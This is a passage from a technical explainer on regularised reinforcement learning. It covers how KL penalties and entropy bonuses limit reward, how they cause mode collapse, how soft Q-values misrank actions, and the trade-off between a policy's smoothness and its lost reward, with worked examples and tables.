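gain = β · (KL(π_β‖ref) + KL(ref‖π_β)).

The formula follows from writing out both divergences. The first is the soft-optimal policy's expected reward divided by β, minus a constant, and the second is the same constant minus the reference policy's expected reward divided by β. When rewards are normally distributed, both divergences equal σ²/(2β²), so the formula again gives σ²/β.

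With rewards of 0 and 1, unlike normally distributed rewards, certain success requires only a finite KL divergence of log(1/p0), where p0 is the reference policy's success rate. Starting from p0 = 0.01, a success rate of 50% requires a divergence of 1.61, 90% requires 3.82, 99% requires 4.50 and 100% requires 4.61. For any reward between 0 and 1, the gain in expected reward is at most √(KL/2). This bound is close when the reference already succeeds half the time. Going from 50% to 90% is a gain of 0.40, and the bound is 0.43. Going from 1% to 90%, the bound is 1.38, which is more than the whole range of the reward.

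The normal model also puts no upper limit on reward, so the performance gap is infinite at every β and only the gain over the reference is meaningful. The model is least reliable at low β. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, it predicts a gain of ten standard deviations. This prediction depends on the shape of the distribution among responses that the reference would produce less than once in 10²² attempts.

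Monteiro Paes and colleagues also rewrite the gain as a covariance that depends only on the reference, so researchers can estimate it from the reference's samples before training. Rare, high-scoring responses dominate this estimate, and if rewards are normally distributed, it takes roughly exp(KL) samples to see enough of them. This is feasible for a KL divergence of 5 but not 50. In their tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to the estimated limit, while two standard training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. The limit already includes the cost of the penalty at its optimum, so that cost does not explain the shortfall.

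### Answers the reference never gives

All the losses so far shrink to zero as β does, provided that p0 is positive. If the reference never gives the best answer, the soft-optimal policy never gives it either, however small β is, because giving it any probability would make the divergence infinite.

Jhaveri and colleagues describe what remains achievable with a modified Bellman equation:

Q_ref(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ess sup Q_ref(s′,·)].

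The essential supremum, "ess sup", replaces the maximum over next actions. It is the smallest number that the value has zero probability of exceeding when the reference policy chooses the action. With finitely many actions, it is the highest value of any action the reference policy takes with nonzero probability. They call a policy reference-optimal if its Q-values are at least Q_ref, and prove that the soft Q-values converge to Q_ref as the temperature falls to zero. Lowering the temperature cannot remove the remaining cost, which is the difference between Q⋆ and Q_ref. This cost can be large even if the reference policy rules out just one action in one state, because any later rewards that depend on that action are lost too.

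Their example has a single state, and the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1. The reference policy chooses uniformly among them. The action 1/2 earns a reward of 1, and every other action earns 0. The reference policy has zero probability of choosing exactly 1/2, so every soft-optimal policy earns 0 and the performance gap is 1 at every positive temperature.

Jhaveri and colleagues list conditions under which this cannot happen. With discrete actions, it is enough that the reference gives every action nonzero probability. With continuous actions, it suffices that the rewards and dynamics are regular enough for the optimal Q-values to vary continuously, so that actions near the best one are nearly as good. They also argue that the failure is hardly specific to regularisation. A neural network that outputs a continuous distribution over actions would also choose the action 1/2 with probability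 zero, so they treat reference-optimality as the best that continuous-control methods can achieve.

A small change to the general bound covers both cases. Let p_ε be the probability that the reference picks an answer within ε of the best. Restricting the reference to those answers loses at most ε of reward and has a divergence of log(1/p_ε), so the earlier argument gives

performance gap ≤ ε + β log(1/p_ε), for every ε with p_ε > 0.

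With a continuous reward, p_ε is positive for every ε above zero, so choosing a small enough ε and then a small enough β makes the bound arbitrarily small. In the example with the single rewarded point, p_ε is zero for every ε below 1, so the gap never closes, however small β is.

A language model normally gives every token some probability, so no response is strictly impossible. But by the exp(−1/β) rule, a response can be so unlikely under the reference policy that it is effectively impossible at a given β. A low starting probability also hinders learning without the penalty. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyses a simplified model of GRPO training without a KL penalty and finds that a model that starts with zero probability of a correct answer never learns one. A very small probability is nearly as bad. If p0 is one in a million and each attempt at the prompt draws 16 samples,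 a thousand attempts have a 1.6% chance of producing at least one success. The 98% loss in the earlier table is relative to the best possible policy, which ordinary training would probably not have found without the penalty either, unless training on other prompts had raised p0 first.

### Narrow references and continuous actions

The reference policy for a robot is often a Gaussian fitted to demonstrations. If the Gaussian is narrow, it gives almost no probability to actions far from its mean, so how much the KL penalty reduces performance depends on whether the mean is close to good actions.

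With the quadratic reward of the previous section, this case has an exact solution. Let the reference have variance s² and a mean at distance d from the best action, and let k be the curvature of the reward. The soft-optimal policy is a Gaussian too. With w = β/(β + ks²), its mean is at distance wd from the best action, its variance is ws², and its expected loss is

(k/2) · (w²d² + ws²).

As s grows, this approaches β/2, which is the τ/2 of the uniform case with β in place of τ. The table uses k = 1 and β = 0.1, so the limit is 0.05.

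| Standard deviation of the reference | Loss if its mean is the best action | Loss if its mean is 1 away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 0.3 | 0.024 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.0045 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

A KL penalty barely reduces performance when the reference policy is narrow and concentrated near the optimal actions. If a narrow reference is concentrated elsewhere, the penalty keeps the policy's loss close to the reference's own loss of 0.5.

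*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment that fixed the reference policy's mean, which attains 60% of optimal performance, and varied only the variance. As the variance shrank, the divergence and the gradients grew very large, training became unstable, and returns collapsed or improved less. The formula predicts part of this, because a narrower reference has a worse soft optimum when its mean is wrong. The unstable training is a separate cause of the lower returns, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

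### Reversing the divergence

The penalty so far has been KL(π‖ref), which machine-learning papers call the reverse divergence. It averages over the trained policy's answers. The forward divergence, KL(ref‖π), averages over the reference's answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) shows that the forward penalty has a different optimum, in which the policy gives each answer y a probability of β·ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)). The constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one.

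From this formula, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an upper bound on the total probability that the optimum assigns to strategies other than the best one. The bound is β times the reference's probability of those strategies, divided by the smallest reward gap between them and the best. For rewards of 0 and 1, the chance of failure is therefore at most β(1−p0).

| p0 | β | Loss with the usual penalty | Loss with the forward penalty |
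|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.45% | 9.9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 98% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 93% | 49% |

The forward penalty penalises the policy for abandoning what the reference does, but hardly penalises it for adopting behaviour that is rare under the reference. Cutting wrong answers from nearly 100% to 10% produces a divergence of about log 10, or 2.3, however rare correct answers were under the reference. Removing wrong answers altogether would make the divergence infinite, so some failures always remain. The resulting loss in performance is close to β whether success was rare or very rare.

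This advantage exists only at the optimum. A training run that never samples a correct answer cannot reinforce it under either penalty. The distinction may still matter for existing systems, since GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated the forward divergence when its designers meant to use the reverse one.

### Equally good answers keep their ratio

With the usual penalty, the relative probability of any two answers at the soft optimum is

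π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂) = ref(y₁)/ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the ratio is the same as in the reference for any β. Suppose the reference gives one correct answer a probability of 1% and another 0.01%, and no other answers are correct. When training has raised the success rate to nearly 100%, the first answer has a probability of about 99% and the second about 1%. Both probabilities have risen by a factor of roughly 100, and lowering β would not make them more equal.

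Both answers earn the same reward, so the policy loses only diversity, which matters if people want several different solutions. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective's optimum is often concentrated on a single kind of answer, so optimising it correctly can reduce diversity. They identify two common settings where this happens: equal rewards with very unequal reference probabilities, and a weak penalty with slightly unequal rewards. In the second setting, with β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other if the reference policy gives both equal probability.

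When an answer that is less likely under the reference policy has a higher reward, β determines which answer the trained policy favours. The two are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log reference probability. In one small simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1, the formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

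They also trained a language model with three billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across a range of coefficients and random seeds, all but one run ended with a single answer, usually 1, which was more probable under the starting model. The formula preserves the ratio between the two answers' starting probabilities, so it explains neither the loss of the rarer answer nor any run that ended with 2. The training process must have contributed. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, which has no penalty, the correct answer with the highest initial probability eventually replaces the other correct ones.

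Dymetman suggests a further cause, which is that a real model may be unable to represent the soft optimum. In a toy problem, a three-symbol sequence was correct if its first and last symbols matched, but the policy could see only the previous symbol when choosing the next. The best policy Dymetman found put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences at β = 0.2, and on one at β = 0.1. The ideal policy would have kept all nine in their original proportions, but the restricted policy could raise its success rate only by concentrating its probability on fewer of them.

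Papers disagree about whether a KL penalty causes such a collapse or prevents it, partly because they use the word differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents collapse because every answer the reference can give keeps some probability. That is correct, but the probability could be as small as 10⁻⁴³. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the pursuit of expected reward and treats the penalty as only opposing the collapse. This seems the better description when answers are equally rewarded. A policy that always gives the same correct answer is then as good as one that varies, unless there is a penalty, in which case the optimum keeps whatever variety the reference had among its correct answers but adds none.

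Adding variety requires changing the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of each good but rare answer by β times the gap in log reference probability between it and a common good answer. This exactly cancels the effect of the reference policy's higher probability for the common answer. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with this change produced the two numbers about equally often and still earned nearly full reward.

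## The bias of soft Q-learning

The losses described so far are those of a policy that already maximises the regularised objective. Soft Q-learning is the most direct way for an agent to learn such a policy from experience. It estimates the soft values and derives its behaviour from them. A soft policy loses reward by choosing at random. Training at a positive temperature and then acting greedily on the learned values doesn't always recover this reward, because soft values can rank actions in the wrong order.

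### The update

Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action and corrects it after each step. Soft Q-learning changes one part of the correction. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent

1. looks up its current estimates Q(s′,a′) for all actions in the new state;
2. combines them into a soft value V(s′) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/τ), where ordinary Q-learning would take the maximum;
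3. forms the target r + γV(s′);
4. moves its old estimate part of the way to the target: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)), where α is the learning rate.

This version uses an entropy bonus. With a KL penalty, the sum in step 2 weights each exponential by the reference probability of that action. Suppose the two actions in the new state have estimated values of 1 and 0, with r = 0, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.5. The ordinary target is 0.9. The soft target is 0.957 with an entropy bonus and 0.645 with a KL penalty to the uniform policy.

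The target doesn't depend on which action the agent takes next, so the agent can learn from data that another policy collected. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, prove that at a fixed temperature the estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal soft Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate falls at a suitable pace. They called the method G-learning. The name soft Q-learning comes from Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, who extended the method to neural networks and continuous actions. With continuous actions the sum becomes an integral, which the agent must estimate from a sample of actions. Unless the sample comes from the soft policy, the estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm of a noisy average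 tends to fall below the logarithm of the true one.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for robot control, alternates between estimating the soft values of its current policy and moving that policy towards the soft policy for those values. *The Point to Which Soft Actor-Critic Converges* (Ma, 2023) proves that SAC reaches the same values and policy as soft Q-learning if it evaluates each policy exactly and can represent any softmax policy. The argument also works for a KL penalty. Practical SAC usually draws its actions from a Gaussian, so it may reach different values and a different policy.

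A one-step target passes information back only one step at a time. Schulman and colleagues also give a target that sums rewards and penalties over several steps, then adds an estimate of the remaining value. This target is correct only if the agent chose its later actions with the soft policy. Otherwise, each later step shifts the target by the difference between the average Q-value of the actions the agent took and the average under the soft policy. *Soft Q(λ)* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) removes this error by weighting each later correction by the soft policy's probability of the actions that led to it. The penalties then cancel out of the formula, and the agent does not need to know which policy collected the data. The paper gives derivations but no experiments. The corrected method still aims to learn the same soft values, so it shares any faults they have.

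### Inflated values, random choices and wrong rankings

Papers use "bias" for three different errors, and a small example shows how they differ. An agent with an entropy bonus chooses between two options, with no discounting. The first ends the episode with a reward of 1. The second leads to a state with ten actions, each of which gives a reward of 0.9. At τ = 0.05, the soft value of the second option is 0.9 + 0.05 log 10, or about 1.015.

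No policy can earn more than 0.9 from the second option, so the bonus the agent expects to collect later inflates that option's soft value. This inflation does not necessarily change the agent's behaviour, because adding the same amount to every action's value leaves the policy unchanged.

The soft policy also chooses at random. It takes the second option 57.5% of the time, which loses 0.058 of reward on average.

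Finally, the soft values rank the two options wrongly, since 1.015 is more than 1. An agent that acts greedily on these values takes the second option every time and loses 0.1. Setting the temperature to zero at deployment therefore increases the loss in this example, because it stops the random choices but leaves the bonuses from training in the values. The ranking is correct only when τ is below 0.1/log 10, or about 0.043. At τ = 0.04, the soft policy still loses 0.045, and the greedy policy loses nothing.

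A KL penalty to the uniform policy can cause the opposite error. Suppose the second option leads to ten actions, of which one gives a reward of 1.2 and the others give nothing. To collect the 1.2, the agent has to move far from uniform, and the penalty lowers the soft value. At τ = 0.1, the soft value is 0.1 · log((e¹² + 9)/10), or about 0.97. A greedy agent then prefers the certain reward of 1 and gets 0.2 less than it could have.

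| What the second option leads to | Best reward | Soft value with an entropy bonus | Soft value with a KL penalty to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actions paying 0.9 (τ = 0.05) | 0.9 | 1.015 | 0.900 |
| One action paying 1.2, nine paying 0 (τ = 0.1) | 1.2 | 1.200 | 0.970 |

The two conventions disagree here only because the first option ends the episode, so it receives neither a bonus nor a penalty. Suppose instead that the first option also leads to a choice among ten actions, one of which pays 1 while the others pay nothing. At τ = 0.05 with an entropy bonus, this option is worth 1.000 and the second, whose ten actions each pay 0.9, is worth 1.015. With a KL penalty, they are worth 0.885 and 0.900. Both conventions now wrongly prefer the second option by 0.015.

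More generally, if k of n actions are tied for best and the others are worse by many multiples of τ, the soft value is about

best value + τ log k with an entropy bonus, and best value + τ log(k/n) with a KL penalty to uniform.

Soft values therefore favour states with many good actions over states that require a precise one. This bias adds up over a long horizon, which is why the earlier two-branch example needed a temperature far below the action gap.

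This preference is part of the design. Haarnoja and colleagues note that their method also seeks out *states* where it can act randomly later, unlike simpler methods that randomise only the current action. An agent that will go on making random mistakes has some reason to prefer such states. Fox and colleagues tested agents in a grid world with a cliff, where each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −5 and the agent explores by acting at random a tenth of the time. Ordinary Q-learning soon learned the shortest path along the edge and kept falling off. The soft learner stayed further away early in training, because ruling out the downward move near the edge would have incurred a penalty, and it lost less reward while exploring. But an agent that will act greedily once trained does not have this reason to avoid the edge.

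Many trained systems output a policy rather than Q-values, so removing the randomness means taking the most probable action. With a non-uniform reference, that action may not have the highest Q-value, because the reference also affects the probabilities. If the reference gives probabilities of 99% and 1% to two final answers with rewards of 0.9 and 1, then at β = 0.1 the worse answer is 36 times as likely as the better one. This happens even in a single decision, where the Q-values are exactly the rewards.

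### Wrong rankings in control problems

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) constructs an example with continuous actions. At the start, half of the action range leads to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the range earns 1 and the rest earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. At τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the soft value of going to the good state is −0.60 and that of going to the bad state is −0.30, so SAC learned to go to the bad state. PPO, run without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good one.

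The cause is the same as with ten discrete actions. When the agent confines itself to a tenth of the range, its entropy bonus falls by τ log 10, or about 2.3, which is more than the difference of 2 in reward. The ranking would have been correct at temperatures below about 0.87. The Gaussian policies that SAC learned made the error larger, with soft values of −1.70 and −0.49, probably because a Gaussian has to be very narrow to keep its tails away from the reward of −20.

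Zhang and colleagues also prove that the error can be arbitrarily large. They take any problem with continuous actions and insert an extra state before each successor of a chosen state. In the extra state, one interval of actions leads to the original successor and another leads to a dead end. Adjusting the widths of the intervals and the reward at the dead end can make the soft-optimal policy in the chosen state follow any distribution, without changing the truly optimal policy. They can do this in every state, so that the soft-optimal policy earns only as much as the worst policy in the original problem. The linear bound on the loss does not rule this out, because it assumes a finite number of actions, while the intervals here can have any width the construction needs.

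A constructed problem doesn't show how often the error matters, so they also looked for it in simulated control tasks. Using the same data as SAC, they trained a second network to estimate values without the entropy term. In one state, a car was about to drift off its path. The soft values were highest for steering further away, while the plain values were highest for a small set of actions that would bring the car back. When they modified SAC to use the plain values wherever the two differed greatly, most of the bad driving disappeared. This is fairly direct evidence that the bonuses caused the failure. However, the plain values are not the best achievable ones, since they are estimated for an agent that keeps following SAC's random policy.

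The same distortion can help during training. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a risky forward lean had a higher soft value than the alternatives, although its plain value was lower than theirs at that stage. The lean later led to higher rewards.

### How far soft values can be from true values

A soft Q-value leaves out the bonus or penalty for the current action, so the earlier ranges for V_τ apply to it with an extra factor of γ. It differs from Q⋆ by at most γτ log|A|/(1−γ), and is never below Q⋆ with an entropy bonus or above it with a KL penalty to the uniform policy. Because the errors all have the same sign, soft Q-values rank two actions correctly if their true values differ by more than this bound, which is 137τ for four actions and γ = 0.99.

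For a general reference and a task of at most H steps, the range is V⋆ − βH log(1/p_min) ≤ V_β ≤ V⋆, where p_min is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any action. The lower limit holds because a deterministic optimal policy incurs a penalty of at most β log(1/p_min) per step. This range is very loose for a language model. If p_min is one in a million, H is 1,000 and β is 0.001, the lower limit is 13.8 below V⋆, even though the reward may only range from 0 to 1. The earlier bound, based on the divergence of an optimal policy from the reference, is usually far tighter.

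These ranges also limit the loss from acting greedily on soft values. Let M(s) be the highest soft Q-value in state s, with an entropy bonus. Because bonuses only raise values, M(s) is at least V⋆(s). Because a log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most τ log|A|, M(s) is at most the immediate reward of the greedy action plus γ times the expected value of M(s′) + τ log|A|. Applying this at every later step gives

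V⋆ − V^greedy ≤ γτ log|A| / (1−γ).

The linear bound for the soft policy is the same as for the greedy policy, but without the factor γ. With four actions, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the greedy policy loses at most 1.37 and the soft policy at most 1.39. Acting greedily can help a great deal in a particular problem, but it hardly improves the bound.

An agent can also obtain bounds while it is still learning. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, start from any estimate Q, however poor, and compute the difference between its one-step target and its current value for every state and action. If these differences lie between m and M, the optimal soft Q-value lies between

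target + γm/(1−γ) and target + γM/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.98 and differences between −0.01 and 0.02, the optimal soft value is at most 0.49 below the target and at most 0.98 above it. Adamczyk and colleagues clip each new estimate to this range, which consistently made learning faster in small mazes. The bounds are exact only if the agent has the smallest and largest differences over all states, and in larger problems it has to estimate them from a batch of data. They prove that clipping does not change the values the method converges to, so the ranking error remains the same.

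### Leaving the bonus out of the average

An obvious remedy is to stop counting the bonus. In place of the log-sum-exp, the agent could use the average Q-value under its soft policy:

boltz(Q) = Σ Q(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(a)/τ).

This Boltzmann-weighted average equals the log-sum-exp minus τ times the policy's entropy. It ranks the two earlier examples correctly, giving a value of 0.9 when all ten actions have a reward of 0.9, and almost exactly 1.2 at τ = 0.1 when one action has a reward of 1.2 and the other nine have none. If the updates converge, they give the true value of the policy the agent follows, without the entropy bonus.

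The difficulty is that they may not settle. An update converges to a single answer if it always brings two different sets of estimates closer together, in which case it is a contraction. Multiplying by γ guarantees this so long as the step that combines the actions never enlarges a difference. If no estimate changes by more than ε, the log-sum-exp changes by at most ε, because its sensitivity to each action's value is that action's probability, and probabilities are positive and sum to 1. The sensitivity of the Boltzmann average to Q(a) is instead

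π(a) · (1 + (Q(a) − boltz(Q))/τ),

which is negative for actions far below the average and can be greater than 1 for good ones. Take τ = 0.1 and two actions with estimates of 0.24 and 0. If the first rises by 0.01 and the second falls by 0.01, the Boltzmann average rises by 0.012 and the log-sum-exp by 0.0085. With two actions the average can enlarge a difference by a factor of up to about 1.2, so multiplying by γ no longer ensures a contraction once γ exceeds about 0.83.

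*An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) shows that this can matter in practice, using a two-state problem in which the update has two fixed points when γ = 0.98 and τ ≈ 0.06. A learning agent that followed its Boltzmann policy bounced between them without settling. Such failures seem uncommon. With the Boltzmann average, eight of 200 randomly generated problems failed to converge within 1,000 iterations, and three had more than one fixed point.

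Their remedy, which they call mellowmax, is τ log((1/n) Σ exp(Q(a)/τ)), where n is the number of actions. Mellowmax guarantees convergence. It converged in all 200 problems and took about 13% fewer iterations on average. But it is the soft value for a KL penalty to the uniform policy, so it also undervalues states that require a precise action, which brings back the ranking error.

Mellowmax gives a value but not a policy, so Asadi and Littman choose the most random policy whose average Q-value equals the mellowmax value. This is a Boltzmann policy whose temperature varies between states and is higher than τ unless all the actions are tied. For two actions with Q-values 1 and 0 at τ = 1, the mellowmax value is 0.62. Their policy therefore has a temperature of about 2 and takes the better action 62% of the time, compared with 73% for the soft-optimal policy.

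### Soft values and noisy estimates

All the errors described so far would remain if the agent had unlimited data. With limited data, ordinary Q-learning is biased too, because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates, and the largest estimate tends to be too high. If ten actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the maximum is too high by 1.54σ on average. The update then passes this error back to earlier states.

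A softened maximum can reduce the overestimation because it relies less on the single highest estimate. With very many equally good actions, the Boltzmann average is too high by σ²/τ and mellowmax by σ²/(2τ), while the error of the maximum keeps growing with the number of actions. The log-sum-exp with an entropy bonus does not reduce the overestimation in the values themselves, because it is never below the maximum.

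Fox and colleagues argue that some temperature removes the bias from each update. The target is too high at zero temperature, because it takes the maximum of the estimated values, and too low at infinite temperature, because it averages over all the reference policy's actions, including bad ones. It changes continuously with temperature, so it must be correct at some temperature in between. The right temperature can differ between states and generally falls as the estimates improve, and the argument doesn't show how to find it. In their grid worlds, updating towards the average value under a uniform policy beat ordinary Q-learning early in training and did worse later, which fits this account.

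The policy loses less value than the size of the overestimation suggests. As Fox and colleagues point out, noise rarely makes the worse of two actions look better when the gap between their values is large, and choosing the worse action loses little value when the gap is tiny. Most of the loss comes from gaps about as large as the noise, just as most of the loss from a positive temperature comes from gaps about as large as τ.

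Song, Parr and Carin (2018), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, studied the Boltzmann average in spite of its convergence problem. Even if the estimates never settle, they eventually stay within a fixed distance below Q⋆. With m actions, and Q_max as the highest possible value, that distance is at most

γ(m−1)/(1−γ) · max{ τ/(1+2τ), 2Q_max/(1+exp(1/τ)) }.

The single-decision analysis gives a tighter limit than the published one. The Boltzmann average is never more than τ·W((m−1)/e) below the maximum, where W is the Lambert function, so the total distance is at most γτ·W((m−1)/e)/(1−γ). For ten actions and τ = 0.1, this limit is 0.11γ/(1−γ), while the published limit is at least 0.75γ/(1−γ). The paper with the published limit also proves that, if all actions have the same true value, the Boltzmann average never overestimates more than the maximum does, and that the overestimation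 falls steadily as the temperature rises.

Song and colleagues then tested the idea on six Atari games, using a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. They changed only the step that combines the next state's values. The agent still took its highest-valued action apart from occasional random moves, so any improvement came from the values rather than better exploration. Both the Boltzmann average and mellowmax beat the maximum in all six games. In Seaquest, the Boltzmann average scored 8,067 and mellowmax 6,476, against 4,090 for the maximum. In Asterix, they scored 8,868 and 11,204, against 197, because overestimation had made the ordinary network's training unstable. The comparison somewhat favours the soft versions, since their reported scores are the best of three temperatures for each game and the maximum has no temperature to tune.

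They also applied the Boltzmann average to double DQN, which already reduces overestimation by using one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. The table gives mean scores over five runs for four of the games.

| Game | τ = 1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.1 | Ordinary maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 3,477 | 10,266 | 6,588 | 5,524 |
| Breakout | 313 | 351 | 304 | 285 |
| Crazy Climber | 107,405 | 111,111 | 104,049 | 96,373 |
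| Seaquest | 272 | 2,701 | 6,254 | 5,695 |

Moderate softening helped in every game, but the best temperature varied by game. At τ = 1, the Seaquest score was a twentieth of the score with the ordinary maximum.

The mellowmax agents were close to the case that opened this section, because they learned soft values at a positive temperature and then acted almost greedily on them. Although these values could rank actions wrongly, the agents still outscored those trained with the true maximum. In these games, at well-chosen temperatures, the errors that softening introduced lowered scores less than the errors it prevented would have.

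## What the lost reward buys: policies that change smoothly with value errors

A higher temperature makes a soft policy change more smoothly with its value estimates, but the policy loses more reward. Under one measure of smoothness, no other rule for choosing actions achieves a much better trade-off between smoothness and reward. It is less clear that the smoothness is worth the lost reward, because a greedy policy's reward is already fairly stable when its value estimates are slightly wrong.

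### How far a soft policy can move

Suppose every Q-value in a state changes by at most ε. The log-probability of an action under the soft policy is

log π(a) = log ref(a) + Q(a)/τ − V/τ,

where V is the soft value of the state. The second term changes by at most ε/τ. So does the third, because a log-sum-exp never changes by more than the largest change among its inputs. The log-probability therefore moves by at most 2ε/τ, and no probability can grow or shrink by more than a factor of exp(2ε/τ). The number 2/τ is the policy's smoothness constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in values.

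When two actions have equal values and τ = 0.1, raising one value by ε = 0.01 and lowering the other by the same amount moves the soft policy from 50/50 to about 55/45. The same change can make a greedy policy switch entirely from one action to the other.

The limit on log-probabilities allows a factor of 1.22 here. A rare action can come close to it, going from 1% to 1.22%, but that hardly changes what the agent does. Total variation is a better measure of the change in behaviour. It is the largest change in the probability of any set of actions, which equals half the sum of the changes in the individual probabilities. The odds of any set can change by a factor of at most exp(2ε/τ), and such a factor moves a probability furthest when it carries it from just below one half to just above. This gives

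total variation ≤ tanh(ε/(2τ)) ≤ ε/(2τ),

which is 5 percentage points in the example.

Jhaveri and colleagues prove a similar bound for any reference policy, with discrete or continuous actions. They show that total variation is at most the smaller of √(ε/τ) and ½ sinh(4ε/τ), or 21 points in the example. For errors below τ/2, they also state a linear bound of about 0.61ε/τ, or 6 points. Their proof gives a constant four times as large, but the stated bound is still correct because the argument from odds gives an even smaller constant, 0.5.

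Errors in the reward have a larger effect because they add up over time. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that changing each reward by at most ε changes each optimal or soft Q-value by at most ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, a change of 0.0001 in the rewards can therefore shift 5% of the soft policy's probability.

A greedy policy has no finite smoothness constant. Xu proves this by starting from a tie, raising the Q-value of one tied action by a tiny amount δ, and using the Bellman equation to find a reward function that produces the new Q-values. That reward function differs from the original by at most (1+γ)δ, yet the greedy policy may have to switch completely. Choosing evenly among tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because with m tied actions, the slightest improvement to one of them shifts (m−1)/m of the probability to it.

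The greedy policy jumps only when the top actions are nearly tied. If the best action's value exceeds the next best by Δ, value errors smaller than Δ/2 don't change the greedy policy, but they still shift a soft policy slightly.

### The least loss for a given smoothness

In *Optimal Approximation*, Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) ask whether another rule could be equally smooth and lose less. A rule here takes the values of n options and returns a probability for each. It loses at most δ if, for every possible set of values, the expected value of its choice is within δ of the highest value.

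They measure the change in the probabilities by Rényi divergence, a family of measures whose order runs from 1 to infinity. Order 1 is the KL divergence. Order infinity is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any probability has grown, so 2ε/τ is a limit on the divergence of order infinity. A rule has smoothness constant c if the divergence never exceeds c times the size of the change in values.

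A soft policy with inverse temperature 1/τ = log(n)/δ loses at most δ and has a smoothness constant below 2 log(n)/δ, a result that Epasto and colleagues credit to McSherry and Talwar. Their own theorem sets a limit for every rule. Any rule that loses at most δ among four or more options has a smoothness constant above

(log n − 2)/(4δ).

The proof needs only two sets of values:

1. Let all n options have the same value. A rule that treats options alike must then choose uniformly. (A rule that favours some options can be averaged over all relabellings without becoming less smooth or losing more.)
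2. Raise one option by 2δ. Every choice of another option now loses 2δ, so the rule must give the raised option a probability of at least one half to keep its expected loss within δ.
3. Moving from probability 1/n to one half on a single option produces a KL divergence of at least ½ log n − 1.
4. The values changed by 2δ, and dividing the divergence by 2δ gives the limit.

KL is the smallest member of the Rényi family, so the limit holds for every order.

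With 1,000 options and a permitted loss of 0.1, the standard recipe gives an inverse temperature of 69 (τ = 0.0145) and a smoothness constant below 138. This temperature is lower than necessary. The exact worst-case loss for 1,000 options is 4.42τ, so τ = 0.0226 is low enough, and the constant falls to 88. No rule can have a constant below 12.3, so some other rule might be up to seven times as smooth for the same loss.

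The theorem can also be used in reverse, to find the worst-case loss for a given smoothness constant. The next table lists this loss for several constants with 1,000 options.

| Smoothness constant | Largest factor on any probability from value errors of 0.01 | Temperature of the soft policy | Its worst-case loss | Worst-case loss that no rule can avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
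| 20 | 1.22 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.061 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 0.02 | 0.088 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 7.39 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.006 |

Halving the smoothness constant doubles the loss in both of the last two columns. The loss also rises with the number of options. At a constant of 20, the soft policy's worst-case loss is 0.11 with ten options and 1.05 with a million. The limit that applies to every rule is weak when there are few options, and with seven or fewer it excludes nothing. All these losses are for the least favourable values. The soft policy loses far less when the gaps between values are much larger than the temperature.

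Another theorem concerns individual choices instead of averages. A rule with a finite smoothness constant in Rényi divergence can't guarantee that it never picks an option more than δ below the best. With two options, that guarantee would force the rule to give all its probability to the first when the first leads by 2δ, and all to the second when the second leads by 2δ. The divergence between those two policies is infinite, so the smoothness constant would be too. Occasional bad choices therefore occur under any rule that is smooth in this sense, not only under soft policies.

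### Rules that drop bad options

Policies that give bad actions zero probability can change smoothly with value errors if change is measured by total variation, because lowering an action's probability from one in a million to zero is then a negligible change. The same change is infinite when measured by Rényi divergence.

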